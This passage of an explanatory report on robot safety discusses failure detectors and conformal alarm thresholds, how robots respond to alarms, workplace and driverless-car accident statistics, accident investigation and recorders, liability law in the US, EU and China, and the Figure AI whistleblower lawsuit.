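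The alarms came at roughly the moment of failure. They preceded the operator's stop by a median of two seconds, and the operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after it went wrong. In a second task, stacking cups, the monitor detected every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

### Setting the alarm

Every detector needs a threshold. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs and note the highest warning score in each. They rank these scores from lowest to highest and set the alarm to go off when a score exceeds the 95th.

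Now the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 runs. It passes the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or slightly less if some scores are equal. For *n* successful runs and an acceptable false alarm rate of α (a different α from the filter's), the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

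*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. Because it uses the highest score in each run, the 5% covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks. Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues use a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run, since a score that is normal while the arm grips a cup may be alarming while it waits.

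The 5% false alarm rate is an average over the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set makes the threshold too low, and the true rate has about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 9%. The risk is greater with fewer runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tested thresholds based on only 19 successful runs. At that size, the rule above puts the threshold at the highest score, and the true rate has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding about 15%.

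This calculation uses only successful runs, so it can't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A detector that produced random numbers would also give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but would catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only recognizing successes, since a guarantee about failures would need data on failures.

The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, because the new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Xu and colleagues kept the threshold from the ordinary runs when they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, and when they replaced the cloth for the spill with a green one. In some of these tests, most detectors flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. The researchers point out that many of the successes were slow or jerky, so some alarms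 may have been reasonable. A threshold based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but somebody first has to collect those runs. In Gu and colleagues' tests on new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five sets of experiments.

Monitors are most needed in these conditions, because learned policies fail much more often in them. A change could equally lower the warning scores, and the monitor would then give fewer warnings as the robot got worse.

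### What should the robot do after an alarm?

Whether a robot should stop when its failure monitor raises an alarm depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be right. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If the robot fails in half of its runs, about 94% of alarms are genuine. If it fails in one run out of 100, then 1,000 runs produce 8 genuine alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 14% are genuine. In that case, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a failure does at least six times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, even assuming that stopping always prevents the failure.

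An unnecessary stop does little harm if the robot is an arm bolted to a table, because the arm can usually hold a cup still until somebody comes. If the alarm is doubtful, the robot can slow down instead, which shortens its braking distance and lets it speed up again if the score falls. Some movements can't be done slowly, though, such as a jump, because a humanoid in mid-air can't delay its landing.

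A robot could also go back the way it came. That path was clear a moment ago, although someone may have stepped into it since. A separate controller should handle the retreat, because the alarm is a reason to doubt the policy.

Calling a person takes the longest. Remote staff connected to the Cruise taxi only when it was already pulling over. The person can also be wrong, as when a remote worker gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. So the robot needs something safe to do while it waits, and stopping may not be safe.

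A false alarm from a failure monitor can cause a crash. Suppose one makes a driverless car stop in its motorway lane, just beyond a bend. The driver behind is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and sees the car from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car behind covers 42 metres before braking and needs another 64 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 64 kilometres an hour.

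It is sometimes safer for a car to slow down gradually and pull onto the hard shoulder than to stop where it is. But the Cruise taxi dragged the woman while it was pulling over, when it should have stayed still. Engineers therefore have to program different responses for different circumstances, and the car has to identify which circumstances it is in, possibly with the same software that set off the alarm.

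A walking humanoid can fall if it freezes mid-stride. The G1 that researchers halted by radio took up to 1.3 seconds to come to a balanced stop, so an alarm half a second before a kick lands would probably come too late for that kind of stop.

### Outside the laboratory

The evidence for detectors of failing policies comes mainly from robot arms handling objects on tables, where a failure means an unfinished task. None of these experiments measured how well a detector predicts that a robot will hit someone. Engineers can't record 30 examples of a robot kicking a child the way they can record 30 failed attempts to put a marker in a cup. Xu and colleagues' approach doesn't need failed runs for training, but without any failed runs it is hard to know how many dangerous ones the detector would miss.

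The test robots also failed often, in 25% to 50% of runs in Liu and colleagues' real-world tests. A company would probably not put such a robot in a restaurant. A more reliable robot would have fewer real failures to detect, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. Staff who have learned that most alarms are false may ignore them or switch the monitor off, just as factory workers bypass a gate switch that slows them down.

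It is also uncertain how much harm an alarm would prevent. Liu and colleagues' system ran live on the robot but only recorded its alarms and did not change the robot's behaviour. Gu and colleagues let failed runs continue and marked afterwards when a person should have taken over.

A detector that uses the same camera as the policy can share the policy's blind spots. If neither network responds to a child at the edge of the image, the policy may carry on and the detector's failure score may stay low. These detectors would also be of little help with a pre-programmed dance. If the robots in Cupertino and Xinjiang carried out their scripts correctly, there was no failing policy to detect. A filter might have stopped the swing or the kick, but only with a sensor that covered the table or the boy.

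Fixed limits and filters are therefore the better protection for people near a robot, provided they use reliable sensors, preferably separate from the policy's. Detectors for learned policies seem most useful today for a supervised arm in a warehouse, where a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time and a missed failure may result in a dropped box.

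## Who investigates and answers for the harm a robot does?

When a robot kills a worker in the United States, the employer must notify the authorities, and the death enters a national count. Nobody seems to keep a comparable count of diners or spectators hurt by robots, so the best statistics come from factories and roads.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power, and 34 involved a robot fixed in one place. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was usually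 clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Many of these robots may have been working as designed. Layne describes an investigation of a worker who was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. The census doesn't separate malfunctions from cases like this, so the 41 deaths it counts are those involving robots, whether or not a robot failed.

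The number also depends on how researchers search. Layne thinks 41 is an undercount because some descriptions probably lacked the search keywords. Yet according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works, had earlier reported 61 deaths for a period two years shorter. They most likely used a broader definition of a robot, but that is a guess. A keyword search without a manual check can also count unrelated deaths. One of the first results for "robot" in *Accident Search Results*, a database run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), is an employee who died of natural causes.

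Injuries are more common than deaths, and researchers have counted them in several ways. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the reports that employers must send to OSHA within 24 hours of an amputation, a hospital admission or the loss of an eye. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers accidents in South Korea.

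| Source | Period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 | US deaths at work |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 | Accidents with severe injuries, at US employers under federal OSHA |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | Compensation claims in Ohio, excluding most very large employers |
| *Critical Hazard Factors* | 2009–2019 | 369 | Reported accidents that injured operators in South Korea |

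Ohio averaged 54 claims a year, more than the yearly number of accidents in all of South Korea, but this is weak evidence that Ohio's robots are more dangerous because 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Suresh and colleagues also included injuries that had nothing to do with a robot's movement. Overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts, accounted for 222 claims, and in 202 the robot had no power.

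To calculate risk from a count, we would need to know how many people worked near robots and for how long. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed a similar trend, there were far fewer deaths per robot by the end. In Ohio, claims fell by about half over 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they had no reliable employee numbers.

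### Crashes on the road

Driverless cars have their own reporting system. In June 2021 the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. The company reports less serious crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 of damage.

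NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 130 crashes over about ten months. Nobody was hurt in 108 of them, and one caused a serious injury. Driverless fleets have grown greatly since then. The reports cover crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi. They leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

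The crash reports don't include the miles driven either, but some companies publish their mileage, so it is possible to calculate a crash rate for driverless cars and compare it with that of human drivers. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for humanoid robots in restaurants.

### What a viral clip can't show

People share videos of robots because something unusual happens in them. Suppose that one robot performance in 10,000 goes wrong, and that spectators post half of the failures but only one in a thousand of the uneventful performances. For every 20,000 performances, they will post about 20 clips of uneventful ones and, on average, one clip of a failure. About 5% of the clips will then show a failure, nearly 500 times the true rate. These numbers are invented, but any strong preference for posting failures makes them look more common than they are.

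The number of clips can also rise while robots become safer. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to make over 100,000 in the full year. With five times as many robots, each half as likely to hurt someone, there would be two and a half times as many injuries to film.

Serious accidents may go unfilmed. The first person killed by a robot in the United States was a car-factory worker struck by a robot arm in 1979. The arm kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour. Public databases that rely on news stories, such as those that list the kicks in Xinjiang and Hubei, will tend to miss cases like this and include minor ones that somebody filmed. A video can still prove that a kind of accident is possible, which is a good reason to investigate it.

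### Reconstructing what the robot did

Investigators want to know what the robot sensed, what its software computed, what commands the software sent and what the motors then did. They begin by copying the robot's records before anyone restarts or updates it, because either could overwrite them. They also have to correct for differences between devices' clocks. If an operator's phone has a clock 0.4 seconds ahead of the robot's, and the robot starts a kick 0.2 seconds after the operator requests it on the phone, the combined records will show the kick starting 0.2 seconds before the request, as if the robot had kicked without being told to.

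Investigators can check whether the measured joint angles followed the commanded ones. They can also feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software and see if it produces the same commands. They can then change one thing, such as adding a table that the robot failed to detect, and see whether the arm would have stopped. For a learned policy, they need the exact network and, if it chooses partly at random, the random numbers it used. Even a perfect replay may reproduce the mistake without explaining why the network made it.

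Records of movement take up little space. For a robot with 25 joints, storing the commanded angle, measured angle and torque of each joint a thousand times a second, at four bytes per number, takes about a gigabyte an hour. Video takes far more, so a recorder might keep only the last few minutes and protect them from deletion after a fall or collision.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a device in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues added a draft procedure for using it. In their fictional example, a neighbour finds an elderly woman called Rose collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about. The robot was supposed to call for help if she stopped moving, but it had not. The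 family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall, made things worse, or only failed to raise the alarm.

Investigators could answer much of this from a recorder's data. If the robot was in the kitchen when Rose fell in the hall, it did not trip her. If its software registered the fall but the call never went out, the fault probably lies in the alarm or the network connection. But the recorder wouldn't show that a rug had slipped, so investigators would also need to talk to Rose and the neighbour. Winfield and colleagues planned to test the procedure by staging accidents with real robots, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. The organisers would know what happened, so they could check whether the investigators got it right. However, volunteers have no job or reputation to protect, so they may be more candid than real witnesses.

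A recorder that stored only the software's conclusions would preserve errors like the Cruise taxi's false record of a side impact. Investigators could identify that error because the taxi had also saved its camera images.

### Who has to keep records, and who can ask for them

The strictest duties to keep records apply to vehicles. California's Vehicle Code requires a driverless car to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to cars that steer themselves on motorways, requires a record of when the system was active and when it signalled the driver to take over.

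Other machines come under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and uses software for a safety function, it must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year. This rule probably wouldn't cover a scripted dancing robot, and it is less clear whether it covers a neural network that stops learning before sale. The data are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation, so an injured person can't use this rule to demand them.

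The same regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. The duty to communicate concerns operators, so a passer-by may not know what the machine will do.

Who investigates depends on where the accident happens. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of transport accidents without deciding who should pay, as it is doing with a Waymo car that passed a school bus. OSHA can inspect a restaurant where a robot has injured a waiter, but its job is to protect workers, so an injured diner would probably have to rely on the police, an insurer or a lawsuit. An insurer or a court mainly needs to know who should pay, and may have no reason to find out why the robot failed or to tell other restaurants about it.

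### Who could be responsible?

Several businesses may have contributed to one harmful movement. Suppose a humanoid in a restaurant swings its arm into a diner. The maker may be responsible if a joint sensor was defective or the robot had no usable stop control. A software supplier may have written a balance controller that does not respond to a stop command. The integrator, which set up the robot for the restaurant, may have loaded a dance too large for the room. The operator may have started the wrong dance, and the restaurant may have put the robot beside an occupied table without training anyone to stop it.

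In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the machine. She compares the human operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left them little practice in flying by hand, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

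The "human error" explanation of the Cupertino dance could be a small example of blame falling on the wrong person. If an employee did press the wrong button, someone else had still decided that one press would start a vigorous dance among diners. But Elish's argument rests on a few detailed cases, which can't show how often this happens.

In most American states, employees who accept workers' compensation generally can't sue their own employer for negligence. A worker hurt by a robot therefore has a reason to sue the robot's maker, even if the employer had removed the fence around it.

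One reply to Elish is that the people who run a robot do control important things, such as where it stands, who may approach it, and whether anyone has practised stopping it. Layne's figures support this for factories, where many of the deaths happened during maintenance. He recommends cutting the power completely and locking it off before anyone goes in, which a robot's maker can't do from a distance.

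This reply applies more to the business than to the employee holding the phone. Management decisions can make a worker's mistake likely. A technician may skip the lock, as factory workers bypass gate switches, because the employer has left too little time to use it. In Ohio, 114 of the 158 claims from the service sector came from temporary staffing agencies, and 98 of those workers had been sent to manufacturing sites. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack safety training and don't know the workplace. OSHA and NIOSH recommend that the agency and the host company share responsibility for them.

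### Suing over a defective robot in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states had until the same date to write it into national law. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive treats software as a product, so both the robot's maker and the supplier of a faulty controller can be liable. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control can be liable as if it had made the robot. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

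A diner would find it very hard to prove a defect in a neural network. The directive helps by letting a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the robot's records, if the claim is plausible. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

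The word "obvious" could be hard to apply to robots. Many viewers saw the Cupertino dance as an obvious malfunction, but the restaurant said the robot was working normally in too small a space. In a European case, the court would have to decide which account was right before applying this presumption. If the robot had worked correctly and the restaurant had put it in the wrong place, the diner might do better to sue the restaurant for negligence under national law.

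### China's identity codes

China has started by making robots traceable. In 2026 a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a registration platform for humanoids, according to *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), a Beijing Daily article on a Beijing government website. Each robot gets a 29-character code, with two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual machine. By early June, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

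It is not clear how binding the scheme is. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), which also appears on a government website, describes a rule of "no code, no market access" and a duty to recall robots that share a defect. But Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that only "group standards" exist so far, and that mandatory ones are still in development. In China, industry bodies issue group standards and companies adopt them voluntarily. The market access rule and the recall duty therefore probably apply, for now, only to companies that adopt the standard.

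Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, gave liability as one reason for the scheme. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said that without trustworthy, real-time data it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a defective product caused an accident. The code alone can't settle that, because it identifies the robot but doesn't record what it did. It could still help investigators find other robots of the same model. The standard also requires repairers to get authorisation before replacing key parts, and then to link the new parts to the code and retest the robot, which would help show whether a repair had caused a fault.

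Another of its rules requires a robot's stored data to be completely erased before the robot is recycled. This protects the privacy of people the robot has filmed, but it could also destroy evidence needed for an investigation if someone makes a claim later. A sensible exception would be to keep the records of any robot involved in an injury.

According to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, the United States and Europe have no equivalent system.

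On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked for comments on whether to start work on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, so there is no final text yet. Global Times reported that the planned standard would require a tamper-proof identifier and define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) adds that it is one of nine planned mandatory standards, with comments open until 9 December and 18 months allowed for drafting. Unitree and AgiBot, whose robots the standard would govern, are among the main drafters.

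### The Figure AI lawsuit

Much of the evidence about a robot's dangers is inside the company that makes it. Robert Gruendel, an engineer, was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that develops general-purpose humanoids. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

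Gruendel alleges that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports his lawyers' claim that the company fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints". Figure AI denies the allegations. It attributes the dismissal to poor performance and says it will contest the suit, according to AllMind, a news-summary site. At the time of these accounts, in late 2025, the case had just begun and no court had tested either side's version.

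A ruling may not reveal how dangerous the robots are. The dismissal claim depends on why Figure AI fired Gruendel, and a court could decide it either way without settling whether his warnings were right. A humanoid strong enough to do useful lifting could plausibly break a bone, but whether it would ever hit anyone that hard depends on its software and safeguards. The public might learn more from the company's safety tests, if the case gets far enough that the company has to produce them.
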